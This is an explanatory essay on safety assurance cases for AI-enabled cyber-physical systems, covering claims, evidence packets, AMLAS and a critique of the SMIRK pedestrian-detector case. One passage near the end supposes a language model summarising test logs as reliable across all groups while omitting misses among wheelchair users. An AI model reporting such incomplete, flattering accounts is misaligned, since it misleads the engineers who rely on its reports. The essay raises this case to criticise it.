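# Assurance cases for AI-enabled cyber-physical systems: from evidence packets to a system-level safety argument

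## Assurance cases and learned components in physical systems

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a required property when used for a stated purpose in a stated environment. When the property is safety, engineers call the document a safety case, and operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways have written them for decades. Cyber-physical systems, such as cars, drones, trains and industrial robots, use software to read sensors and act on the physical world through brakes, motors or valves. Many now contain a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Safety arguments for machines usually rely heavily on such written rules.

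### Hazard, risk and operating conditions

A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm in some conditions. A car approaching a pedestrian without braking is in such a state, even if the pedestrian steps back onto the kerb unharmed. *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2025), the vocabulary part of the 15026 series of international assurance standards, uses the wider term "dangerous condition". To describe one properly, an analyst has to name the harm, the events that bring the system into the state, and the events that turn the state into harm.

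Risk combines the severity of a harm with its likelihood. A safety case argues that the risk is tolerable, not that it is zero. ISO/IEC/IEEE base tolerable risk on what a society accepts in a given context, according to its current values. No test can measure what a society accepts, so somebody has to set the target before engineers can argue that they have met it.

Safety also depends on where and when the system runs. The operational design domain is the set of conditions (roads, weather, speeds, users) in which its designers intend it to operate. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of a driver assistance system designed for freeways in daytime and good weather. Such a system should not operate outside those conditions, so it needs a way to detect fog or dusk. If that detector is itself a learned component, it will make mistakes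 too.

### What an assurance case contains

ISO/IEC/IEEE define an assurance case as an auditable artefact that offers "a convincing and sound argument for a claim" based on tangible evidence in a given context.

A claim is a statement that is either true or false. In its full form, it specifies a property of the system, the limits within which the property must stay, the uncertainty allowed, how long the claim holds and under which conditions. "The car is safe" specifies almost none of these. "The memory board fails less than once per thousand years of operation" is a claim because someone could find it to be false. This example is adapted from the part of ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022) on the structure of assurance cases.

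Evidence is the data the argument refers to: results of tests, inspections, simulations or audits. Each item of evidence also needs a record of its scope, uncertainty and assumptions. The argument connects the evidence to the claim, usually through several layers of subclaims, and gives a reason, called the warrant, why each step holds. Context defines the terms, such as which software release the case covers and what light level counts as "daylight". An assumption is a proposition that the argument uses without supporting it. Adelard, a safety consultancy, points out that an explicit assumption can mark an uncertainty or a matter another party has to settle. For example, a carmaker might assume that owners keep the windscreen in front of the camera clean.

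The word "sound" makes the definition very strict. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and it is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. No finite number of test drives entails that a car will be safe next year. To make the argument valid, its author has to add a premise, such as that the test roads resemble the roads customers will drive on, and the argument's soundness then depends mostly on whether that premise is true. ISO/IEC/IEEE concede that uncertainty enters through the inferences, the context and the trustworthiness of the evidence, and they leave readers to judge whether the evidence suffices. The strict wording is still useful because it encourages authors to write down the extra premises.

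The standard does not prescribe a notation for drawing the case, but two are common. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) shows the case as a tree. Claims appear as "goals" in rectangles. "Strategies", in parallelograms, describe how a set of lower goals supports the one above it. "Solutions", in circles at the bottom, point to evidence. Context, assumptions and justifications are attached at the side. The reference text is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) in Britain.

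Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) has only the three kinds of node in its name. An argument node links a claim to its subclaims and contains the reason the subclaims are enough to support it. *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance* (Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues, 2019) describes building blocks for such arguments, drawn from an analysis of real safety cases. Decomposition splits a claim into parts. Concretion replaces a vague term with a precise one. Substitution moves from a claim about one object to a claim about an equivalent object, such as from a test-track prototype to the production car. Evidence incorporation attaches a result directly to the claim it supports, and calculation derives one value from others.

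The choice between the two matters less than their users sometimes suggest. A bad inference can be about as hard to spot in a tidy diagram as in prose, and the SCSC lists "leaps of faith" among the common errors.

Safety cases grew out of British industrial regulation. After the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, Parliament introduced nuclear licensing, under which operators became responsible for justifying the safety of their plants. In July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. In 1990, Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that every offshore operator submit a safety case to the regulator, and regulations of 1992 made this a legal duty. These documents were mostly long prose, in which a reader could easily lose the argument. Tim Kelly developed GSN at the University of York in the 1990s to address this, and SCSC still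 prints the six-step method from his doctoral thesis, *Arguing Safety*. AMLAS, a more recent method for building a safety case around a learned component, also comes from York.

### From hazard to test in a conventional system

The National Academies list the usual steps of a safety assessment: hazard analysis, risk assessment, mitigation, safety requirements, design, verification and validation, maintenance, and certification. The example of a small machine shows how these steps connect.

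A robot arm works inside a fenced cell, and the hazard is that a worker may walk in while the arm is moving. The analysts find the risk too high, so they put a light barrier across the entrance and require the arm to stop within 200 milliseconds (an invented figure) when anything breaks the beam. A programmer writes a short routine that cuts power to the motor when the sensor signal drops, and a reviewer checks the routine against the requirement. Testers then break the beam with the arm moving fast, moving slowly and standing still, and time the stop. The safety case links these records back to the hazard. The tests and the review show that the code meets the requirement, and meeting the requirement reduces the risk to a tolerable level.

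For bigger systems, standards specify how much of this work engineers should do. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety functions, assigns each function a Safety Integrity Level (SIL) from 1 to 4, and tables list the measures that suit each level. Adler and Klaes (2022) point out in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* that an auditor can check every document the tables require even though nobody has written down why those documents show that the system is safe. The committee behind the standard made that argument once, implicitly, for the kind of software it had in mind, which is fine as long as new software is similar.

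### What weakens when the component is learned

Suppose we replace the light barrier with a camera and a trained model that recognises people. The hazard and the top of the argument stay the same, but the first difficulty is in the requirement.

Nobody can turn the requirement "Stop when there is a person in the cell" into a complete written specification over pixels. According to the National Academies, the specification of a learned component is its set of training examples, and such a specification "will always be incomplete". A reviewer who used to check the routine against the requirement must now compare the requirement with millions of numerical weights. *The Safety of Autonomy* traces part of the problem to the task itself. People driving from York to London fill in many details that nobody specified, and an autonomous system leaves those decisions to a machine that lacks their understanding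 of the world.

Exhaustive testing cannot make up for the gap. The light barrier has only two possible inputs, a whole beam or a broken one, but a black-and-white image of one million pixels with 256 shades each can take 256 to the power of one million forms, a number with about 2.4 million digits. Conventional programs can also have enormous input spaces and incomplete specifications, but an engineer who can read the code can often divide the inputs into groups that the code treats alike and test one or two from each. Engineers have no comparable way to find such groups for a trained model. They have to assume a kind of smoothness instead, where an input between training examples gets a response between theirs, and the National Academies warn that some algorithms have difficulty delivering it. Formal proofs of robustness exist for narrow classes of image changes but do not scale to large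 networks, so verification has to rely on testing again. On public roads, the car will also meet objects that appeared in nobody's data, even inside its operational design domain.

Testing measures how often a model fails on a sample of inputs, because nobody can state in advance which inputs will cause a failure. The failures are usually not random, since most trained models return the same output each time they receive the same image. Their error rates are also high by the standards of safety engineering. Adler and Klaes put typical misclassification rates for common tasks between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000, whereas a SIL 4 safety function has a target of 1 failure in 10,000 to 100,000 demands. Even the lowest rate in the typical range is ten times the highest rate in the SIL 4 range.

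I would not lean on that comparison too hard.

The figures date from 2022, the SIL targets formally cover random hardware faults and not software, and one misread image need not cause a failed stop, since a camera delivers many images a second. More seriously, the average hides where the errors fall. Training tends to favor accuracy on common cases over accuracy on rare ones, and a model can score well by relying on irrelevant features. The National Academies describe a classifier for bears and dogs that identified bears by the snow in the background.

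Retraining a learned component can also invalidate earlier test results. When a programmer corrects one routine in a conventional system, colleagues can usually show which other routines are unaffected, so the old test results for those still count. Retraining, however, can change nearly every weight in the model. A new release that handles wheelchairs better may handle children worse, and only new tests would reveal it. Manufacturers can't avoid this problem by training once and stopping, because the National Academies regard a continuing loop of detecting novelties, collecting data and retraining as a requirement for systems in open environments.

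Adler and Klaes doubt that new SIL tables for machine learning would work, because the existing tables don't include how effective their measures are, which leaves no standard for a new measure to match. They propose that developers argue, case by case, that their chosen measures are sufficient. This seems right, but it shifts work to developers more than it reduces it, because they now have to produce the argument that the committee used to leave unstated.

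### A car that brakes for pedestrians

In this example, a car has a camera behind its windscreen. A trained model uses the images to detect pedestrians and estimate their distance. A conventionally programmed controller uses the model's output to determine when to brake. The operational design domain is dry urban roads in daylight, at up to 50 km/h. All the figures are invented for the example.

At 50 km/h the car covers about 13.9 metres a second. If half a second passes between detection and full braking, it travels 7 metres in that time, and at a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared it needs another 12 metres to stop. The total is 19 metres. A requirement to detect every pedestrian in the car's path by 25 metres therefore leaves a margin of 6. The safety argument, from the top claim down to the evidence layer, might run as follows:

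1. **Top claim.** Throughout the service life of this software release, on dry urban roads in daylight and at up to 50 km/h, the risk that the car strikes a pedestrian because it braked late or not at all is tolerable.
2. **System subclaim.** The car stops short of any pedestrian in its path at 25 metres or more, except at a rate below the target from the risk assessment.
3. **Component subclaims.** The camera model reports the pedestrian by 25 metres, the controller and brakes reach full braking within half a second, and the brakes deliver the deceleration.
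4. **Lowest claim about the model.** On test images that represent the operational design domain, this release of the model misses pedestrians at 25 metres no more often than its share of the target allows.
5. **Evidence layer.** Evidence packets, each holding the result of one analysis together with what a reader needs to judge it, cover the hazard analysis, the data checks, the model tests, the simulations and the track tests.

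This short version is incomplete. At that speed, no detector can protect a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van 10 metres ahead, so the full case needs another branch, perhaps a lower speed beside parked vehicles. It must also cover braking hard for a pedestrian who is not there, which can cause a rear-end collision and will probably happen more often with a model tuned to miss nobody.

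The claims about the controller and the brakes rest on familiar methods, but the claim about the camera model (line 4) does not. The steps from test results to line 4 and from line 4 to line 1 are both doubtful. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda focused on large general-purpose models, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) still list the composition of evidence and certification over the system's life among the research challenges. They also stress that one model's strong benchmark score does not establish that the integrated system behaves correctly. For the braking car, it remains to be settled what must accompany a set of test results before a sceptical reader can use it as evidence for line 4, and how much line 4, if true, establishes about line 1.

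## What an evidence packet contains

An evidence packet contains the result of one analysis and what a reader needs to judge it: what the analysts examined and how, what they assumed, how uncertain the result is, and where the records are. For the braking car, one packet might contain the results of testing the camera model on recordings of pedestrians, and another might contain a proof about the brake controller.

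Safety engineers have no settled definition of "evidence packet", and the main assurance standards do not appear to use the term. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) uses it for a record with thirteen fields that an AI writing system needs before it can put a claim into a scientific paper. The fields include the scope of the claim, the strength of the evidence and a human owner. The paper's caution that a packet "does not make unsupported claims true" also applies to safety.

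The closest engineering counterparts to evidence packets have other names. The Object Management Group's Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM) is a data format that lets software process an assurance case, and its artefacts represent the items that the case refers to. Software developers use signed attestations, for example in the in-toto framework, to tie a statement such as "this server built this file" to the exact file by its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that will almost certainly change if the file does. An attestation is a good way to identify a file and a signer, but the signer does not have to state assumptions or uncertainty.

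Several papers define their own bundles. *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026), on groups of cooperating AI programs, combines the records of a run with their provenance, the rules in force and a statement of how complete the records are. In *AI Deployment Authorisation*, Saparning (2026) proposes a bundle that covers a whole deployment, from security tests to legal declarations. In *SEAL-DT*, Varlamis, Zindros and colleagues (2026) build an "assurance package" for each simulated security scenario, with its experiments, tests, reports and a list of file hashes. A packet is smaller than the last two bundles because it covers only one analysis. If that analysis proves faulty, engineers can withdraw its packet and keep the others.

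### A packet for the pedestrian detector

The packet below records a test of the camera model in the braking example. The test is relevant to the lowest-level claim about that model, which is that the model misses pedestrians at 25 metres no more often than its share of the target allows.

| Field | Packet PD-017 (all names and numbers invented) |
|---|---|
| Finding | The model missed 12 of 4,000 pedestrians, or 0.30%. A miss means no detection by the time the car is 25 metres away. The finding does not cover distance estimates, false alarms or braking. |
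| Versions | Camera model 4.2 with confidence threshold 0.40; camera C3; car computer software 7.1; test set T9 |
| Conditions covered | Dry urban roads in daylight at 10 to 50 km/h, in five cities, April to September 2025. The 4,000 pedestrians include 310 children and 38 wheelchair users. |
| Method and tools | Replay of recorded video on the car's own computer; true distances from lidar, a laser sensor; scoring script 2.3. The safety manager approved the threshold and the definition of a miss before the test. |
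| Assumptions | The encounters are independent of each other. The five cities resemble the places where customers will drive. Lidar distances are right to within 0.2 metres. The windscreen is clean. |
| Uncertainty | Under these assumptions, the true miss rate is below 0.49% with 95% confidence. |
| Failures and exclusions | Misses: 6 children in low sun, 2 wheelchair users, 4 others. The team recorded 4,060 encounters and excluded 60: 45 without a lidar distance and 15 with corrupted video. |
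| Provenance and integrity | Test team B, 3 June 2026; an engineer from outside the team checked the scoring. Recordings and scripts in archive A-17; hashes of all files in a separate signed register |
| Expiry | Any change to the model, threshold, camera or windscreen; any extension of the operating conditions; discovery of test images in the training data; otherwise 3 June 2027 |

A carmaker could probably fill in much of an evidence packet from documents it already writes. The British standards body BSI (2025) published a worked example of such documents for a learned object detector in a car, based on the ISO/PAS 8800 specification for AI in road vehicles.

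### What goes wrong without each field

If the finding had been "the model passed", a reader could not tell whether the testers had counted people or images. A car waiting at a crossing records hundreds of close-up images of the same few people, and in a count of images these easy cases could hide the misses at 25 metres. It also helps to list what the finding does not cover. *Evidence Records for Public-Record Changes* (2026) formally requires one list of the claims that a record supports and another of the claims that it does not.

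An evidence packet needs version numbers because without them a good result can end up attached to a release that nobody tested. It also needs the confidence threshold, since a lower threshold makes the car detect more pedestrians but also brake for more shadows. The test set needs its own version number because relabeling the difficult images changes the score even if the model stays the same.

The packet lists the conditions because, without them, somebody would eventually quote the 0.30% figure for rain. *PRISMA* (2026), on pharmaceutical knowledge, attaches to every answer a list of the conditions under which it holds and a list of those under which it does not. The counts within the conditions also matter. PD-017 covers wheelchair users, but it includes only 38 of them, and the model missed 2. That is about 5%, but 38 people are far too few to estimate the rate precisely.

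The method field lets another team repeat the test. If engineers find a bug in a tool, such as version 2.3 of a scoring script, they can also use the field to find every packet that relied on it. The field should also record when the team made its decisions, because a team that picks its threshold after seeing the results can make almost any model look better than it is.

A reader who does not know the assumptions will take the uncertainty figure at face value. If the testers had driven past the same 50 volunteers 80 times each, they would still have 4,000 encounters but much less information, and the 0.49% would be too optimistic. Without the uncertainty field, a small test can look better than a larger one that supports a tighter limit on the failure rate. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, calculates that showing a failure rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence takes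 299 independent trials without a failure. Zero misses in 300 encounters therefore supports an upper bound of about 1%, while 12 misses in 4,000 supports one about half as high.

The exclusions are easy to overlook. If the model had missed all 60 excluded pedestrians, the rate would be 72 in 4,060, or 1.8%, which is six times the reported figure. It is unlikely to have missed them all, but a reader can only calculate this worst case if the packet lists the exclusions.

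A reader can use the provenance to find the recordings and to know whom to ask. *Evidence Records* points out that the hash has to be stored outside the file it protects, because adding it would change the file's hash.

Finally, a packet without expiry conditions stays in the safety case until someone thinks to question it. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, written for the US Department of Defense, call for checks that are periodic or triggered by particular events, and PD-017 has triggers of both kinds. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines with learned components, warns against assuming that evidence for one configuration is still valid after a "material change". People will disagree about what counts as material, especially shortly before a product launch, so it is better to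 write down the obvious triggers well before then.

### Logs, reports, certificates and diagram nodes

A raw log is the data a machine records before anyone uses it to answer a particular question. The videos and model outputs behind PD-017 are raw logs, and the packet links to them. A test report may contain everything in the table, but it often covers many tests and need not have an expiry condition. An engineer could turn a good report into several packets in an afternoon.

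A certificate records a decision, which PD-017 does not. In Saparning's proposal, an authority permits a deployment by signing a certificate that contains an expiry date, a revocation status and the hash of the evidence file behind it. If the model had missed 400 pedestrians, nobody would issue a certificate based on PD-017, but it would be just as good an evidence packet.

An evidence node, such as the circle in Goal Structuring Notation, only marks where a packet belongs in the argument. Several nodes can point to the same packet, and an author can draw a node that points to none.

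### Integrity and relevance

A record has integrity if nobody has altered it since a known moment, and it is relevant if it bears on the claim. Hashes help only with integrity. For example, an unaltered record of a test on motorway images at night is irrelevant to a claim about city streets in daylight. A tester's note about children the system failed to detect may be highly relevant, even if anyone could have changed it.

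Tan illustrates the difference with a structural analysis of an aircraft wing spar. Before the analysis, Tan recorded 61 hashes for the specifications, criteria, material data and core tools, and all 61 were unchanged afterwards. Tan takes this to show that others can repeat the process, but not that the model matches a physical spar.

Varlamis and colleagues make a similar distinction. Their ten-stage method ends with a list of hashes, but they also label how mature the evidence is, from "planned" through "internally validated" to "deployed". In one of their five scenarios, an attacker replays an old message to influence a traffic controller. The package can support the claim that the simulated system blocked the message, but not that a real junction is protected, because all five scenarios ran on synthetic data. They also decline to claim that a chain of hashes alone would make the evidence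 admissible in court.

Integrity checks also can't detect changes made before the hashes are computed. A tester who deletes unfavorable runs first ends up with an intact record of a misleading test. *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* goes a little further than hashing by looking for records that contradict each other or come from the wrong source. When this check fails, the outcome is "measurement_invalid", which is neither a pass nor a fail. Safety packets could use a similar third outcome, since a broken test provides no evidence about the detector.

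Relevance is a matter of judgement, and it depends on the reasoning that links the packet to the claim.

### Four kinds of obligation

The entries in a packet rest on different kinds of support, which Tan's framework labels. The framework is meant for engineering work that involves AI, and it attaches a record to each unit of that work. The record lists obligations, which are conditions that must hold before anyone can rely on the result.

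- **Proof:** a mathematical proof settles the condition.
- **Empirical:** data support the condition, with statistical uncertainty.
- **Organisational:** a person or body with the authority to do so has recorded a decision.
- **Engineering:** reviews, tests or past experience support an assumption that nobody has proved.

Tan reserves the word "discharged" for proofs. The other obligations are only "satisfied with stated evidence".

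PD-017 contains all four. The miss rate is empirical. The lidar's accuracy is an engineering assumption, which a calibration record could support. The safety manager's approval of the definition of a miss is organisational. A proof supports the formula behind the 0.49%, but it assumes that the encounters are independent, which only data or engineering judgement can support. Tan divides statistical guarantees in the same way.

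The labels are useful mainly because they make it harder to pass off a signature as a measurement. The manager's approval shows that the manager accepted 25 metres as the cut-off. It does not make 25 metres enough if the brakes need 30 metres on worn tyres.

The wing-spar study shows the framework in use. Tan divided the analysis into 17 units, and all 17 records were "ready" before the run, meaning that each obligation had evidence Tan considered adequate. An AI model wrote the program that generates the spar's geometry, and the result passed all 23 automatic checks at the first attempt. At the highest load, the stress in the flange was 246.5 megapascals, about half of the 469 at which the material yields. However, the figure had been 182.6 on a coarser computational mesh, a change of 26%, and Tan had set a limit of 5% in advance. The evaluation program therefore withheld a pass and left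 the question to engineering judgement. Setting the limit in advance guarded against the temptation to report a comfortable safety margin.

This was a single study of an idealised structure, and its author carried out all the reviews. The AI helped to design the spar but is not part of it, whereas a camera model is part of the car that uses it. Tan also describes using a statistical test, calibrated on a sample, to choose which AI outputs to accept. This is the closest of Tan's arrangements to the pedestrian test, but Tan did not try it in the study.

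### Safety assertions that software can read

If packets have a fixed format, software can check them before every release. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, AAAI 2026) proposes a "Formal Safety Assertion" with six fields: property identifier, description, metric, value, evidence and context. The evidence field holds the hash of the tested item and a link to the logs. In Zhao's example, an image classifier keeps an accuracy of 0.85 under a standard set of adversarial attacks, and the context field lists the model type, dataset and software version.

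This covers roughly half of PD-017. There are no separate fields for uncertainty, assumptions, exclusions or expiry, although an author could fit some of them into the context.

Zhao illustrates the format with a chatbot that looks up answers in a collection of documents. The collection has 8,000 documents with an accuracy of 0.95, and the operators add 2,000 with an accuracy of 0.80. A rule takes the weighted average and issues a new assertion with the value 0.92. This value is correct if both figures are correct and the two sets do not overlap, but nobody has examined the merged collection. To tell that the value was calculated rather than measured, a reader would have to open the evidence field, which points to the two older assertions.

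Later in the walk-through, a monitoring service finds factual errors in 50 of 1,000 sampled answers, or 5%. The operators' policy sets a limit of 3%, and the software automatically restores the previous version above 4%. The sample is compatible with true error rates from about 3.8% to 6.5%, so the true rate is clearly above the 3% limit but could still be slightly below 4%. Restoring the previous version may well be sensible anyway, but whoever sets such a policy should know how much the decision depends on chance.

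Zhao's proposed future extensions include confidence intervals and, for properties that are hard to measure, signed expert reviews. The paper's demonstration involves no physical system.

### Three hard cases

**A valid result for the previous version.** The carmaker has released model 4.3 but has not tested it yet. PD-017 remains true of model 4.2, but its first expiry condition has been met, so it no longer supports a claim about the model in the car. The engineers should still keep it as a baseline and as a warning to check cases with children in low sun. *MutMem-V2* (2026), on the memory of AI agents, has a separate label for such historical evidence, which authors may cite for comparison but not as a current result. The claim that model 4.3 differs only slightly from model 4.2 may be true, but it is a new claim. The natural way to support it is to run model 4.3 on the same 4,000 encounters,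 which would produce a new packet.

**A result with failed runs removed.** If somebody deletes the 60 excluded encounters from PD-017, writes "none" in the exclusions field and then computes the hashes, all the hashes will match. The packet is defective under the definition, but nothing inside it reveals the defect. To detect it, a reviewer needs a count from outside the packet, such as the recording car's log, which still shows 4,060 encounters. *MutMem-V2* has two rules that help here. Every quantitative claim must name its denominator, and missing evidence never counts as a success.

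Honest exclusions can also mislead. Leaving out the 45 encounters in which the lidar failed could bias the results, even though the failure has nothing to do with the camera model. If the lidar lost its readings mostly in low sun, the team has removed encounters from the same conditions in which the model missed six children. The packet should therefore give the conditions of the excluded runs as well as their number. Tan sets a good example by reporting in a footnote that an earlier attempt failed because of a wrong file path, even though the AI-written program never ran.

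*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) notes that AI tools may now select, summarise or produce the evidence in an assurance case. Suppose a language model reads the test logs and writes that the detector "performed reliably across all groups of pedestrians". This sentence is not an evidence packet, because it gives no denominator, versions or uncertainty and omits the 2 misses among 38 wheelchair users. The team can include it as a reading aid if they label it and link each statement to the records. Tan similarly keeps AI material as labelled advice and leaves the decision to an authorised person.

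A language model that does part of the analysis, for example by sorting the videos by whether they show adults or children, is a tool. The method field should give its version, its instructions and its error rate on videos that people have sorted by hand. A human signature on the output does not replace that error rate. Tan cites a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations from an AI system made people more likely to accept its recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were correct.

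## How successive analyses supply the evidence

The analyses behind a safety case depend on each other. For example, testers cannot count misses until someone has defined a miss, and the definition should come from the hazard. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, puts these analyses in order. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the method, and *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) revises it.

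AMLAS has six stages, and each ends with a piece of argument in Goal Structuring Notation. The York group supplies a template for each piece, called a pattern, with blanks for the details of the system. The completed patterns and the documents they refer to form a safety case for the learned component, though not for the whole car. Applied to the braking car, the stages look like this:

| Stage | Input | Output | Claim it supports | Packet for the braking car |
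|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the car, its surroundings and the model's role | Safety requirements for the component | The component meets its share of the system's safety requirements in the defined environment | The calculation behind "report pedestrians by 25 metres" |
| 2. Safety requirements | The component's safety requirements | Measurable requirements for the model; a validation record | The measurable requirements preserve the intent of the original ones | An expert review or simulation of the proposed miss rate |
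| 3. Data management | The measurable requirements | Data requirements; three data sets; a log and checks | The data are sufficient for developing and verifying the model | Counts of pedestrians by age, distance and light, with a labelling error rate |
| 4. Model learning | The requirements, development data and internal test data | The chosen model; a development log; internal test results | The model and its development process are adequate | Internal test results for model 4.2 and the reasons for choosing it |
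| 5. Model verification | The chosen model, the requirements and the verification data | Verification results; a justification of the data | The model meets the requirements on data its developers did not use | PD-017, the test on 4,000 pedestrians |
| 6. Model deployment | The verified model; descriptions of the car and its surroundings | A log of deployment assumptions; integration test results | The component still meets its safety requirements inside the car | Track tests of detection and braking on production hardware |

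Scoping defines what the component must do without mentioning machine learning. The analysts must consider what else could prevent the harm. If the car also had a radar that could trigger the brakes, they could allow the camera model more misses. They can also count on a human driver, but Hawkins and colleagues note that people tend to trust automation too much.

In the second stage, engineers turn this duty into numbers they can check. Performance requirements set limits, such as a maximum miss rate. Robustness requirements list the conditions, such as rain or glare, in which the model must stay within those limits. To validate the numbers, engineers can ask experts to review them, or they can simulate a car whose detector meets them and see whether the car hits anyone.

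Paterson and colleagues want the data to be relevant to the place of use, complete across the listed conditions, accurately labelled and balanced between classes. Developers train and tune the model on one set and compare candidate models on another, the internal test data. A separate team withholds the verification data from the developers until they consider the model ready.

The verification data should contain more than the usual share of difficult but realistic cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog, so they do not have to be balanced. Such a set is good for finding weaknesses, but its miss rate does not estimate the miss rate on ordinary roads. The lowest-level claim about the braking car concerns images that represent the car's operating conditions, so that claim also needs a representative set.

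For some models, engineers can also prove mathematically that, for example, simulated fog below a certain density does not change the classification of any image in the verification set. The proof covers only those images, and someone still has to establish how the simulated density compares with real fog.

### Where the chain can break

Each stage takes the earlier outputs as given. Suppose the engineers of the braking car require the model to detect pedestrians at 15 metres instead of 25. The data team collects images of pedestrians at 15 metres, the developers train the model, and the testers measure a very low miss rate. Every packet is correct, but at 50 km/h the car needs 19 metres to stop. AMLAS is iterative, so a failed test can send the team back to an earlier stage, but here no test fails until somebody runs the model in a real or simulated car.

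Paterson and colleagues' example of a stop-sign detector shows how a requirement can lose its connection to the hazard. They start from the number of stop signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles and derive three requirements. The detector must find a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

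The 95% figure does not show how the misses are distributed across signs. A detector that never detects one stop sign in twenty, but finds the other nineteen in every frame, would be right in about 95% of frames, and the car would drive through one stop sign in twenty. The number of frames is a good substitute for the number of signs only if the misses are spread across many signs.

Paterson and colleagues then combine the three requirements into a single requirement for a mean average precision of at least 0.90. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real signs that the detector finds. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve, and mean average precision is its mean over the object classes. Suppose a detector finds the stop sign in 92% of frames, never finds it in the other 8%, and raises no false alarms. Its average precision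 for stop signs is 0.92, so it passes, although it falls short of the required 95%. Paterson and colleagues ask for a justification that the score implies all three requirements, but no such justification can succeed for a threshold of 0.90.

The data can also fail to match the operational design domain. In the same example, the car will drive in Britain but the images come from Germany. The proposed remedy is to remove images with signs that British roads do not have, but the remaining images still show traffic on the right, with most signs on that side too. The images also come from a different camera than the car's, with the same resolution and "comparable" performance. Both differences may be harmless, but a packet would have to list that as an assumption and support it.

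Finally, the model deployed in the car may differ from the one that was verified. Developers often train a model with one software library and deploy it with a lighter one that stores the model's weights at lower numerical precision, which can change the outputs. Paterson and colleagues therefore have the testers repeat the verification on the deployment hardware. This is simple, but a team under pressure may be tempted to skip it because the model still has the same name.

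### SMIRK, a worked example from 2022

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete AMLAS safety case for the learned pedestrian detector in SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. SMIRK's developers, from Swedish research institutes and companies, believed this was the first full application of AMLAS by people outside the York group. Newer detectors exist, so SMIRK's error rates are a poor guide to current technology, but the case is still useful because anyone can inspect its steps.

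When SMIRK's radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, a trained model checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second trained model, the out-of-distribution check, then tests whether the detected object resembles the training data. It compresses and reconstructs the object's image, and a large reconstruction error marks the object as unfamiliar. If the object passes this check and satisfies a few simple rules, SMIRK brakes at full power.

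The operational design domain is deliberately narrow, covering only single-lane rural roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and moves in a straight line at constant speed. The analysts identified two hazards, failing to detect a pedestrian and braking for something that is not a pedestrian ("ghost braking"). They rated the first as more severe but easier to control, because the driver can still brake.

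All the images come from the simulator. The team ran eight human figures through 616 scenarios each, and five geometric shapes through 20 each. They trained the model on three of the figures and kept three others for verification: a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. Engineers from a company that had not developed the model ran the verification. The results on these unseen figures were:

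| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With out-of-distribution check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses within 80 m | at most 1% in the specification, 3% in the test | 0.13% | 2.3% |

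The largest position error was 12.8 centimetres, within the 50-centimetre limit, and the component processed images faster than the required ten per second. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements.

The specification allows two or more misses in 1% of five-image sequences, but the test applies a limit of 3%, and the paper does not explain the change. The complete component's rate in the table is 2.3%, so it passes the test but fails the specification. The 94.4% in the top row, however, understates performance because the team divided by all images, including those without a pedestrian. Counting only images with a pedestrian gives about 98%.

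A detection counts as correct if the area shared by the predicted and true boxes is at least half of their combined area. If the model finds a distant child but draws the box badly, the test records a false detection, even though braking would be right. The out-of-distribution check rejected all the geometric shapes, so the remaining false detections were mostly children with badly drawn boxes.

Borg and colleagues describe children as the most troublesome group. The detector missed many of them beyond 80 metres, where a child covers only a few pixels. The complete component identified 99.4% of the children within 80 metres and missed 0.81% within 50 metres.

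However, judging by the published counts, the construction worker appears to be a bigger problem. The out-of-distribution check added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres: 2,546 of the worker, 203 of the child and 13 of the businesswoman. Each figure went through the same scenarios, which gives roughly 30,700 images per figure within 50 metres. The complete component therefore missed the worker in about 8% of the images at this distance, above the 7% limit it meets on average. Borg and colleagues do not discuss this.

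The explanation probably lies in the second stage. To prevent ghost braking, which is braking for something that is not a person, the team required the component to reject false detections that do not "resemble the training data". The training data contained three adults in casual or business clothes, so a construction worker may well look unfamiliar even though he is a person. Once the check has rejected an object, SMIRK treats it as an anomaly for the rest of the encounter, so one bad image can be enough to prevent braking.

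The numerical limits are also only loosely connected to the hazards. The 93% comes from an illustrative example in the AMLAS guidance, and earlier research inspired the 7%. Borg and colleagues checked the 93% in feasibility and system tests but did not derive either figure from a tolerable rate of collisions.

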